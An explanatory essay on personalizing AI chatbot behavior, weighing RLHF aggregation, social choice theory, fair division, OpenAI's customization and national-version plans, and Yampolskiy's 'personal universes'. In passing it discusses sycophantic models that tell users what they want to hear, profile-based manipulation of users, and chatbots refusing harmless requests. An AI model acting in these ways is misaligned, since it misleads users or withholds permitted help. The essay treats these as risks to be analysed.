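# Personalized AI behavior as a way to divide contested value choices

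## What it means to divide a choice about AI behavior

Personalizing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means making it behave differently for different users, through their instructions, settings, or stored conversations, or through training. Most people encounter this in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users disagree about what a chatbot should say on politics, which content it should produce, and how cautious it should be. Its developer can look for one answer to such a disagreement and apply it to everyone, or let each user have the behavior they prefer, which turns one public choice into many private ones.

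People disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be. When they ask whether a second-hand car is worth its price, some people want to hear "no". Others also want the caveats, such as that the price would be fair if the car had a full service record, or that a mechanic should look at it first. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an illustrative example of this kind of dispute, in which 60% of the people who judge a chatbot's answers prefer direct ones and 40% prefer caveats. The developer could make the chatbot blunt for everyone because more people prefer that, or add a switch that lets each user choose.

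### One rule for everyone

Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one rule, or one training signal, for everybody. Voting is the familiar form. A less visible form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers commonly use to train chatbots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's picks. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

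The method assumes that there is one true scoring of answers and that people's picks depart from it only through random error. If 40 people out of 100 pick the caveated answer because they like caveats, the method treats them the same as 40 people who misread the question. In the usual version, the predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two scores. A split of 60 to 40 gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Although this gap is small, if the last step of training simply maximizes the score, the chatbot gives the blunt answer every time. Developers normally restrain this step to keep the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, so it still gives some caveated answers, but not specifically to the people who prefer them.

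Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make this hidden vote explicit by using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. An open procedure would be easier to defend, but some people would still lose, and the choice of procedure can determine who. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count, which gives points by rank and which some standard forms of RLHF implicitly follow, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, puts B first. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another, because 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A.

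The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, any method of combining people's rankings that meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions must let one person dictate the result. Gârbacea uses the theorem to motivate personalization but grants that its formal conditions do not carry over directly to RLHF. The case for personalization hardly depends on the theorem. The dispute over caveats has only two options, so majority rule produces no paradox, but 40 people out of 100 still get a chatbot they do not want.

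The same person can also lose on several choices, as Gârbacea points out, by being in the minority on formality, level of detail and style all at once. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of the three, and their views on one are unrelated to their views on the others. If the majority's preference is adopted each time, about 22 people in 100 get everything they want (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and about 6 get nothing they want.

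### Why a setting is not like a slice of cake

Fair division is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how to share things. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (2019) defines the problem as allocating resources among people with different preferences so that each considers their share fair by some stated criterion. The standard example is a cake with different toppings. If one person cuts and the other chooses, both can be content, but any slice one person eats is no longer available to the other.

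The best-known criterion is envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. When people divide a choice about AI behavior, each user's share is the behavior that user receives. If s_i is user i's share and u_i(s) is the value of share s to that user, then envy-freeness requires u_i(s_i) ≥ u_i(s_j) for every pair of users i and j.

In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) applied this criterion to automated decisions about individuals, such as which advertisement or credit card offer a person sees. Such outcomes differ from cake, they noted, because assigning one to Alice does not prevent anyone from assigning it to Bob too. They call these outcomes "non-excludable", though economists would more often call them non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Giving each person their favorite outcome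 is therefore always free of envy. The same holds for a chatbot's manner, because one user's choice to switch the caveats on does not prevent another from doing the same.

Envy-freeness alone does not favor personal settings. A single rule for everyone is also envy-free, because all the shares are identical and nobody can prefer another person's. Under a blunt rule, the 40 people who want caveats are badly served, but they have no one to envy. In addition to being envy-free, personal settings give each person the best share available to them. A difference between shares also need not be a grievance. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, Bob is offered a credit card with worse terms than Alice's, such as higher annual fees. This is not unfair if he is more interested in his own card, perhaps because its rewards program suits him better.

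Some resources remain scarce. A setting that is just a line of instructions takes little computing to run, but a version trained for a single user needs extra parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and someone has to store and load them. Gârbacea cites a system called S-LoRA that serves thousands of these small add-ons at once from a single graphics processor, and regards the remaining obstacles, including memory bandwidth and new users for whom the system has no data yet, as engineering problems. That seems fair for computing, but developers' effort is harder to scale. Someone has to write, test and repair each setting, and even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of human judgments for products that billions of people may use.

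A good fit is scarce too. A setting that adds caveats can work worse than the blunt one because fewer people tested it. Envy can then return, since a user may want the speed or polish of someone else's version. The company also has its own aims. Balcan and colleagues built their method for cases in which the assignment that costs a company least is not the one users like best.

### Choices that divide and choices that do not

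A choice is divisible if people can settle it differently for each person without changing what anyone else receives. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group that cannot agree on a restaurant. The diners can split up and eat where they please, so that a minority doesn't have to go somewhere it really dislikes. Their contrasting example is the United States federal government, which may want to adopt a single AI system that affects all citizens. In their view, adopting two systems would amount to splitting the country in two.

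A choice is most often indivisible because it has external effects, which are benefits or harms that one user's AI brings to people who did not choose its behavior. The caveats about the car affect hardly anyone except the buyer, while a threatening letter that a chatbot writes on request affects the person who receives it.

Even when users can each make a choice for themselves, someone still has to set a default and a bound for everyone. The default is the behavior a user gets before choosing anything, so a new user's switch between blunt answers and caveats has to start at one or the other. The bound is a limit on behavior that no user may change. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which users control features such as style, tone and length, while the standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties stay the same for everyone.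 Value-laden and sensitive topics fall in between, and Gârbacea would let systems personalize them only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. These limits are meant to depend on whether a behavior affects people other than the user, but accuracy does not fit neatly, since a wrong answer about a used car mainly hurts the person who asked.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew a related distinction between conflicts over more or less and conflicts of either-or. His *Social Conflicts as Pillars of Democratic Market Society* (2013), an essay that first appeared in 1994, defends conflict and bargaining as sources of strength in a democracy, against thinkers who wanted more community spirit. He thought the most manageable conflicts were those over more or less, such as wages or taxes, where the parties can split the difference and bargain again later. Either-or conflicts, such as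 those between rival religions or language groups, have no such midpoint. William Galston, a scholar of American politics quoted in *Half a loaf* (2023) on the blog *Just the social facts, ma'am*, similarly says that compromise is much harder over "matters of right and wrong rather than more and less".

Personal settings divide a conflict by letting each user choose separately, rather than by splitting an amount as Hirschman's bargainers do. The developer could settle the dispute over caveats with a moderately blunt chatbot, which would give each camp part of what it wanted. A switch lets users choose for themselves, so they don't need a compromise, and it works even where no compromise is possible. For example, whether a chatbot should ever swear is an either-or question if everyone shares one chatbot, but with a switch each user can have a different answer.

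Personalization can divide a dispute only when people are arguing about their own chatbots. Someone who thinks no chatbot should swear at anybody gains little from a setting that stops the swearing on his own account. So whether a dispute can be divided depends on what people are asking for, not just on its subject.

### Sixty users and forty

A small example illustrates the gain from dividing a choice. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 60 want blunt answers (setting A) and 40 want answers with caveats (setting B). Each user values their preferred setting at 1 and the other at 0.

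| Arrangement | Value to the 60 who want A | Value to the 40 who want B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B for everyone | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A or B at random for each answer, A 60% of the time | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Each user's own setting | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Conitzer and colleagues consider compromises like the random arrangement. Chatbots already produce their answers partly by chance, and always giving the same answer to a controversial question might be unfair. In this example, the random arrangement spreads the value more evenly than majority rule does, but the total falls from 60 to 52, and every user gets the wrong manner some of the time.

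Switching from A for everyone to personal settings raises the total from 60 to 100. It is also a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, because the 40 go from 0 to 1 each and the 60 keep what they had. The gain equals the size of the group that would otherwise have lost. It would be 10 with a 90/10 split and 75 with four settings that had 25 supporters each, so in this simple model dividing the choice helps most where opinion is most scattered.

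Personal settings also remove the need to compare how strongly different people feel. If caveats were worth 3 to each of the 40 people who want them, giving everyone B would yield a total value of 120, compared with 60 for A. A developer choosing one option for everyone would then have to decide whether the stronger preference of those 40 outweighs the milder preference of the other 60.

Gârbacea claims a "genuine Pareto improvement" for personalization in general, arguing that minorities get better service and the majority loses nothing. In the example, this holds only if offering setting B leaves the A users no worse off. Suppose that B works imperfectly, so that it is worth q instead of 1 to the people who want it, and that the developer's divided effort takes c away from each A user. The total becomes 60(1 − c) + 40q. With q = 0.8 and c = 0.05, that is 57 + 32 = 89, still far above 60.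 But the 60 A users are now slightly worse off, so this is no longer a Pareto improvement, and somebody has to judge whether the gain to the others justifies that loss. If only B falls short and the A users are unaffected, it is still a Pareto improvement for any q above zero.

All these figures depend on the assumption that each person cares only about their own share. In the notation used for envy, user i's welfare is u_i(s_i). If welfare instead depends on the whole list of shares, u_i(s_1, ..., s_100), then moving 40 people from A to B may change how well off the other 60 are, even though their own setting stays the same. Conitzer and colleagues warn that splitting up may divide people unnecessarily. In the restaurant case, a diner who wanted everyone's company more than any particular dish is worse off when the group splits up.

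The table leaves open how often one person's setting helps or harms somebody else, whether people's objections to settings that never affect them should count, and what happens to the information people have in common when their chatbots answer differently. The 100 in the last row also depends on chatbots behaving as their users chose and on someone having picked acceptable defaults and bounds.

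## The case for letting each user choose

### Ties and chatbots

Economists argued for dividing choices among individuals long before chatbots existed. The best-known version of the argument comes from Milton Friedman, who wanted government to do far less than it did. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) wrote that political decisions usually end in a law that applies to everyone, so they tend to enforce conformity. In a market, each person can vote "for the color of tie he wants and get it", without having to wear the color the majority prefers. Friedman called the result "unanimity without conformity", since everyone can be content while wearing different ties.

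Friedman also thought that markets protect the agreement politics depends on. Each issue that people have to settle together strains their willingness to live under common rules, especially when they "feel deeply yet differently" about it. If people choose their own ties and most other goods in the market, voters have fewer issues left to agree on and a better chance of agreeing on them. Friedman regarded majority rule as an expedient, good enough when a matter is small and the minority doesn't mind much. He noted that few people would let a bare majority decide about free speech.

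With AI behavior, the developer takes the legislature's place. When it trains one chatbot on everybody's judgments, 60 people who want blunt answers can outvote 40 who want caveats, and the 40 have to submit. If users can switch between the two styles, each gets the one they want, just as each person can choose the color of their own tie. The argument about strain also applies. Users, developers and governments have to agree on some things, such as whether a chatbot may help someone build a weapon. If they also had to agree on swearing and caveats, they would have more to fight about, and the losers might be less willing to accept the limits that matter.

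Friedman attached conditions to his argument, and most of them have a counterpart here. A market cannot give two neighbors different amounts of national defense, so defense is an indivisible choice. Someone who pollutes a stream forces the people downstream to exchange good water for bad. Friedman called this a "neighborhood effect", which is an external effect in the sense used here. He also wanted government to set and enforce the rules of the game, much as bounds do for a chatbot.

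Two of his conditions are harder to meet. He claimed that an exchange benefits both sides only if it is voluntary and informed. A buyer can see what color a tie is, but a user who switches on a setting called "candid" may not know how it changes the answers to medical questions. He also relied on competition between sellers to protect a buyer from any one of them. OpenAI chooses all the settings ChatGPT offers, much as a single shop chooses which colors of tie to stock. A user who dislikes the selection can switch to another company's chatbot, so the condition roughly holds as long as several companies offer similar ones. It holds less well for someone who would have to leave years of stored conversations behind.

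Joel Waldfogel, an economist who taught at the Wharton School, disputed the tie example. According to a summary in the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, his book *The Tyranny of the Market* argues that markets serve mainly large groups when a product has high fixed costs and people's tastes differ. For example, a typical American city has only one major newspaper. Waldfogel found that Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations, where the paper catered more to white readers. By the same logic, a man who wants a blue tie gets one only if enough other people want blue too. *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* (2007), a post on the blog *Organizations and Markets*, objected that comparing markets to government goes too far, because the government taxes the minority to pay for the majority's tie.

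Although Waldfogel was arguing against Friedman, his reasoning favors personal settings. He expected the problem to shrink as markets grow and customization gets cheaper, and a chatbot setting can be a few lines of instructions. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). A taste shared by one person in 10,000 would not keep a city newspaper in business, but 80,000 of those users would have it. The tie argument therefore probably fits chatbots better than it fit newspapers, and perhaps better than it fit ties. Testing a setting properly still costs money, however, so very rare tastes may remain badly served.

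### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI adopted a version of this argument in February 2023, after users had complained that ChatGPT's answers were politically biased or offensive. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) laid out the company's three-part plan. First, OpenAI would improve the default so that more people would find ChatGPT useful without changing anything and feel that it respected their values. This included fixing cases where ChatGPT refused harmless requests or complied when it should have refused.

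Second, users would define their AI's values "within broad bounds". OpenAI saw AI as a tool for individuals, who should each be able to customize it within limits set by society. It accepted that this would allow answers "that other people (ourselves included) may strongly disagree with". Third, the public would have a say in the defaults and the bounds, because the company thought people should make many of those decisions collectively. It had started by inviting outsiders to test its models and asking for comments on AI in education.

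The same OpenAI post warned that customization taken too far could enable malicious uses and produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A bound against external effects covers malicious use, which mainly hurts other people. But sycophancy mainly hurts the user, who may have asked for it and may enjoy it. Justifying a bound against it therefore requires a different argument, that people sometimes choose badly for themselves. Friedman accepted such reasoning for children and for people he did not consider responsible, and he called it the most troublesome ground for government action.

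OpenAI also argued for user choice as a way to avoid concentrating power. Its charter, the company's statement of principles, commits it to avoiding an "undue concentration of power". In its view, it would break that commitment if it alone decided how AI should behave, or if it built one system for everybody. By this reasoning, whoever sets the behavior of such a widely used system has influence over all its users, and letting users set it themselves spreads that influence out.

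That is a strong reason to let users choose, but it applies only within the bounds the company sets. Customization alone would still leave the company with the power to write those bounds and the default, decide which settings exist, and withdraw any of them. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because it presented public input as another way to avoid concentrating power. The argument supports customization and public input together, and in 2023 OpenAI said its work on public input was at an early stage.

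OpenAI went further in January 2025, when *The power of personalized AI* (2025) said that one person's customized ChatGPT may respond very differently from another's and that this is "very much by design". New settings let users describe the traits they wanted, how ChatGPT should talk to them, and any rules it should follow. A scientist might want it to act like a lab assistant, while someone caring for an elderly relative might want a supportive tone. OpenAI compared this to the way democracy respects differences of opinion. The usage policies still set limits, and the default was still an objective point of view, as required by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

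If an AI is meant to behave differently for different users, two users who get different answers to the same question have not necessarily found a fault. OpenAI hoped that publishing its rules would let people tell whether an answer they disliked was a bug or a deliberate choice. Personalization makes this harder for outsiders, because someone who sees a screenshot of an offensive answer can't tell whether it came from the AI's default behavior or from the poster's instructions.

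Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, restated the case in November 2025. She wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that "millions of different ways ChatGPT shows up in the world" would be far better than one version that the company picked for everyone. The release she was announcing offered seven preset personalities besides the default, including candid, quirky and cynical, which changed the style of the answers but not the model's capabilities. Choosing a personality gives users less control than choosing an AI's values would, but they could still write their own instructions, which the company said the new models followed more reliably. Simo used her husband as an example to explain the risk of sycophancy. If she could edit his traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but she could see why that would be a bad idea.

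Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's new default model would tailor its answers more closely to each user, with paying subscribers on the web getting the enhanced version first. Unlike customers in the tie shop, who pick a color, these users get personalized behavior that they may never have asked for.

### Why one model serves minorities badly

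*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses the personalization of language models as a small change to a formula. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, w_t, from the words before it, w_<t. Personalization changes the probability it uses from p(w_t | w_<t) to p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i stands for user i, so two people can type the same words and get different answers.

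The system can learn about the user from explicit signals, such as stated preferences and ratings, or from implicit ones, such as the way someone phrases a question. Friedman's argument most directly supports using explicit signals, because the user is actually choosing when they give them. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that a personalized model gives people what they would endorse on reflection, and they are especially cautious when the model relies on implicit signals.

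They object that very few people shape the usual method. Developers had typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, following guidelines from a few researchers, for systems that hundreds of millions of people use. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They compare the result to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits well enough if your build is average, while a tailor can make one that fits you.

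Gârbacea argues that behavior designed for the average person may fit badly because that person may not exist. Suppose 60 people want answers of 100 words and 40 want answers of 500. A developer who minimizes the average squared error would choose 260 words (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500), a length nobody asked for. Gârbacea calls this kind of outcome "preference mediocrity". In the dispute over caveats, by contrast, the majority gets exactly what it wants and the minority gets nothing. Which failure occurs depends on whether a compromise exists and on how the developer combines people's judgments.

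The people who supply the judgments are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. Gârbacea gives the example of a model that describes a Western wedding when someone asks what a wedding looks like. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) contains a mathematical result about how this imbalance affects small groups. It defines a group's "alignment gap" as how much lower the shared model scores, by the group's own standards, than the best possible model for that group. The gap widens as the group's preferences diverge from everyone else's and as its share of the training data shrinks. Developers can close some of the gap by recruiting more people from the group. But if the group's wishes conflict with other people's, increasing its share of the data reduces another group's share and makes the shared model fit that group worse.

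Gârbacea's claim of a Pareto improvement also depends on how many features users can set. If they can set only one, the majority gains nothing and may lose a little. With ten unrelated features that each split people 60/40, only about 6 people in 1,000 are always in the majority (0.6 to the tenth power). Almost everyone then has something to gain, which can offset a small loss. In reality people's tastes are correlated, so the group that is always in the majority is larger than this. The claim is still strictly false if that group loses anything at all, but it gets closer to the truth as the number of features users can set grows.

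Critics reply that current chatbots are good enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them and many seem satisfied. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have never tried a version made for them, and that overall satisfaction figures hide the people who are consistently in the minority. The first answer is weaker because it applies equally to any untried product. She also cites gains of 15 to 30% on a benchmark of personalized writing tasks, though such tests are only early evidence of whether models can deliver what users choose.

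Personalization may also create extra work for the people who most need it. Users whose tastes match the default can start right away, while everyone else has to find the settings, write instructions and correct mistakes. Turning caveats on or off takes a moment, but teaching a chatbot an uncommon dialect could take months. Kirk and colleagues expect this burden to fall hardest on minority communities, because the defaults suit them least, and they describe it as a form of unpaid labor for the company.

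### What Arrow's theorem adds

Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that no method of consistently ranking three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The method must handle any rankings people might have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, a condition Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

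Standard reward training violates the last condition. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when people's preferences differ in ways the data does not record, this training ranks answers by Borda score, which is the average chance that a person prefers an answer to another one from the pool. An answer's score can therefore change when the pool changes.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on these comparisons leans toward red. Without green, blue beats red by three to two. Including green therefore changes the result from blue to red, even though everyone prefers red to green.

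This supports Gârbacea's modest conclusion that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral, because whoever drew up the list of answers helped to pick the winner. It fits less well with her complaint that aggregation favors majorities, since three of the five people wanted blue and red won. Reward training can pass over a majority's favorite when a smaller group's favorite is widely acceptable as a second choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same tendency in the Borda count, which favors consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement.

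Arrow's theorem doesn't settle whether developers should personalize. It shows that every method of combining preferences has some defect, which is as much a reason to choose a defect openly, as Conitzer and colleagues recommend, as it is to personalize. They add that a similar theorem applies when a group needs only a winner, so developers can't avoid the problem by giving up a full ranking. Gârbacea cites Arrow only as motivation, because his theorem concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF optimizes a continuous score.

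Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) describe extensions of Arrow's theorem to economies in which people care only about their own goods. Even when preferences are private in this way, a society that tries to rank whole distributions of goods runs into the same difficulty as one that tries to rank laws. Chatbot settings avoid this difficulty because one user's choice takes nothing from anyone else's. A single arrangement gives every user their first choice, so the developer can adopt it without ranking the others.

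That reasoning works only for divisible choices, and Arrow's problem still applies to the rest. Gârbacea's proposal still needs one rule about which content harms other people. She wants people to settle such rules through open deliberation and to let others contest the result. They will disagree, so someone will have to combine their views.

### How far the user's control would reach

All of these advocates want some limits on what users control. Kirk and colleagues list nine benefits of personalization and eleven risks, and often the same feature produces both. A more useful model may make people depend on it. One that seems more empathetic may lead them to form unhealthy attachments or disclose too much, and one that respects their values may reinforce their biases. Removing a risk would often remove some of the benefit, so they propose limiting personalization in proportion to the harm.

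One proposal has three tiers, each overriding those below it. The top tier is the law, which rules out things like incitement to genocide. Each developer then adds its own limits, and users may change whatever remains. Gârbacea's bounded personalization instead sorts behavior by kind into three classes.

| Proposal | Users decide freely | Users decide within extra limits | Same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
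| OpenAI (2023) | Values and behavior inside broad bounds | No separate class | Hard bounds, with public input |
| Kirk and colleagues | Reading level, style, what the memory keeps | Matters that pose social risks or divide opinion, such as political stances, as each developer permits | Content that the law forbids |
| Gârbacea | Style, tone, length, format, technical level | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

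Under Kirk and colleagues' scheme, one developer might allow far-left or far-right positions while another permits only centrist ones. A user turned away by the first company can try the second, so competition between sellers provides some of the choice, as Friedman wanted. Gârbacea's classes would apply at every company.

Politics falls in the middle column under both schemes, although it is among the disputes that make personalization attractive. Besides transparency and user control, Gârbacea would require constraints that keep the system from reinforcing biased or harmful patterns. Her scheme works best for tone and format, where people are least likely to disagree, because on a question like immigration, someone's decision about which patterns are biased or harmful is very close to the dispute that personalization was supposed to avoid.

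Critics also object that society needs shared standards. If every user's chatbot behaves differently, it is hard to audit the system or hold anyone accountable for it. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because a system can adapt its style while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety, and because today's chatbots already behave inconsistently. She is right in principle, but an auditor has to check that the commitments hold under every combination of settings, and ten on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations.

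Gârbacea's reply to the worry about manipulation is less convincing. A system with a detailed profile of a person can predict which arguments and emotional appeals will persuade them. She responds that a shared chatbot manipulates people too, by imposing the majority's norms on them. That may be so, but a shared chatbot lacks the profile that makes tailored persuasion possible. She takes the danger more seriously elsewhere in the paper, where she warns that a system might gradually shift what its users want toward whatever is commercially or politically valuable, and then serve those wants as if they were the users' own. Users would then benefit less from getting what they want.

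Another objection is that people's preferences are too unstable to rely on, since they change with mood and with how a question is worded. Gârbacea replies that expertise and preferred style change slowly, while urgency and appetite for risk may change within a day, and that a good system would treat the two kinds differently. This is plausible, and it suggests giving users a lasting setting for style and letting them state their other preferences as they go.

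### A universe for each person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed an extreme version of this idea. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divides the problem of making an advanced AI serve humanity into three tasks: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy assumed that future methods would solve the first task. He thought the second was probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposed skipping it. A superintelligent AI would instead give each person a simulated universe that they could not tell from the real one, and would keep adjusting it to that person's values.

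People might live in these universes as software copies of themselves, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. They could choose to face danger, or to be a king or a villain. The other inhabitants would be designed to behave like people without having experiences, so one person's choices would not harm anyone else, provided the inhabitants really feel nothing. Nobody would have to compromise even on small details, and residents could undo actions they regretted. Yampolskiy added that if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe.

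The computers running these simulations would still be in the real world, which Yampolskiy calls base reality. A system there would have to protect the simulations from sabotage and divide resources among them. Yampolskiy lists both as open problems, although he expects base reality to be easier to secure once most people have left it. He suggests there would be enough computing for everyone, citing an estimate that our galactic supercluster could power trillions of such universes. But computing is still scarce, and a resident could always ask for a bigger universe or more copies of themselves, so the system needs a rule for dividing the supply that applies to everyone.

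Whoever controls the machines that run these simulated universes would also hold more power than any chatbot company, because they could alter or switch off every universe at once. Giving each resident complete control inside their own universe would not limit that power. The residents could hardly supervise the controller, especially if they forgot they were in a simulation, which Yampolskiy thinks would probably be desirable. OpenAI's argument about concentrated power therefore applies much more strongly here.

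Yampolskiy claims that his proposal is "strictly superior" to a single world for all possible agents except those who value "decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents". These are people who want other people's worlds to suit their occupants less well. Even for everyone else, "strictly" goes too far. If the shared world already suited someone perfectly, they would gain nothing from a private one, just as the 60 people who like blunt answers gain nothing from a switch.

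The exception is also narrower than it needs to be. It covers spite, and perhaps the wish that nobody play the villain, even in private. The economist Amartya Sen's paradox about individual rights involves preferences of that second kind. The exception does not cover people who want one another's company. Yampolskiy allows two or more people to share a universe if they can accept a common set of values, and he would give them the option of a "divorce", but he concedes that a shared universe fits each of them less well. They must again combine their preferences, on a small scale. A mother whose grown children each leave for a universe of their own is worse off even though she bears them no ill will, unless her own universe supplies convincing copies of them and she has forgotten that they are copies.

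## Two rival answers: versions for groups and one rule for everyone

Two alternatives to personal settings let people keep more in common. A developer can make a shared version for each country, community or political camp. Or it can keep the same behavior for everyone and look for a fairer way to decide what that behavior should be.

### Splitting into groups

Conitzer and colleagues describe two ways to divide people into groups that each get their own AI system. A developer can group people before asking what they want, as when each country builds a system from its own citizens' judgments. Or it can collect everyone's judgments first and then group the people who agree. Users who think an existing system serves them badly might also pool their resources and build their own.

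How much separate versions for groups help depends on how the groups form. Suppose the 100 users who disagree about caveats live in two countries of 50 people each. In one country, 40 want blunt answers and 10 want caveats. In the other, 20 want blunt answers and 30 want caveats. A blunt chatbot for everyone satisfies 60 people. If each country follows its own majority, 70 people are satisfied, but the 20 people in the second country who want blunt answers lose the chatbot they preferred. The change is therefore not a Pareto improvement, whereas personal settings would be one in the same idealized case. If both countries had split 30 to 20 in favor of blunt answers, dividing by country would have changed nothing.

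Grouping people by preference would satisfy all 100, but only because there are two styles. Suppose instead that people split 60/40 on each of three unrelated features, and that the developer offers one version with the majority's choice on all three and another with the minority's. If all users pick the version that suits them better, they get their preferred choice on an average of 2.28 of the three features. A single majority version would lower that average to 1.8, and personal settings would raise it to three.

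Versions for groups therefore fit individuals less well than personal settings do, and the case for them has to rest on what group members share. In *Liberalism and Pluralism*, the political theorist Richard Bellamy (1999) describes such an argument by the philosopher Michael Walzer, though Bellamy rejects much of it. Walzer thinks goods get their meaning from the society that uses them. Bread can be a staple food or the body of Christ, and the right way to distribute it depends on which it is. In his view, a society is just if it lives by its members' shared understandings, and outsiders who override those understandings act unjustly. He considers the nation state the closest thing to a world of shared meanings, because language, history and culture come together there.

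If Walzer is right, an American company's idea of a balanced or polite answer has no special authority in Estonia. A country could also use a national version to settle questions that individuals can't settle separately, such as what a chatbot should teach in public schools.

### National versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI began offering national versions in May 2025 through OpenAI for Countries. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), the company wanted to help partner countries build data centers that would serve localized versions of ChatGPT to their citizens, and it hoped to start with ten projects. It presented the program as a way to spread AI based on democratic rather than authoritarian values, so it never intended to let each country choose its AI's values freely.

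OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that the company was testing for students in Estonia, which used the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI argued that only a few countries can develop the most capable models themselves, so most need to adapt an existing one. Users who want to leave a company and build their own system face a similar problem, since they may end up still depending on that company.

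OpenAI lets localization change the language and tone of ChatGPT's answers but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds. Some limits apply to every use of OpenAI's models, including a ban on enabling persecution or mass surveillance.

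Three days after OpenAI published these rules, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that the company was working with G42, a technology conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the country's dialect, culture and laws. Under OpenAI's rules, a user there should at least learn that ChatGPT left something out of an answer because of the law. That notice is much less useful to someone who can't look the matter up elsewhere.

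Minorities inside a country have the most to lose from a national version. A government that negotiates with OpenAI speaks for the whole country, and people who disagree with it may have little say over which norms count as local. Bellamy makes a similar objection to what he calls "segregation", the strategy of managing deep disagreement by letting groups live as separately as possible. A state might divide territory between cultures, for example, or give religious or ethnic groups control of their own affairs. He argues that cultures have internal disputes too, and that Muslims and Catholics are also women and men, colleagues and neighbors. Separating people along one line of conflict leaves the other conflicts in place, and at worst it "opens the door to oppression by the dominant elite".

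The ten people who wanted caveats in the first country suffer a mild version of this. A woman would suffer a worse version if the leaders of her religious community decided what its chatbot told her about divorce. She might be better off with a personal setting, or even with one rule for the whole world. Leaving the group is rarely practical, because she would have to give up her community to get a different chatbot. A student whose school provides the national version can't easily leave either.

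### Differences between languages

Users can end up divided even when nobody has decided to divide them. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) measured the slant of five models, or how far their answers favor one political side, in English, Spanish and French. They used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each statement, the models had to choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers submitted each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and repeated the whole questionnaire four times in each language.

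All five models came out left of center on economics in all three languages, but their scores varied by language. GPT-3.5, the oldest of them, scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Most of the large shifts from English in the other models were to the left. GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further left in French than in English, while Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, hardly moved. When the researchers ranked the models from left to right, or from libertarian to authoritarian, four or five of the ten pairs changed order between English and one of the other languages, though some of those pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

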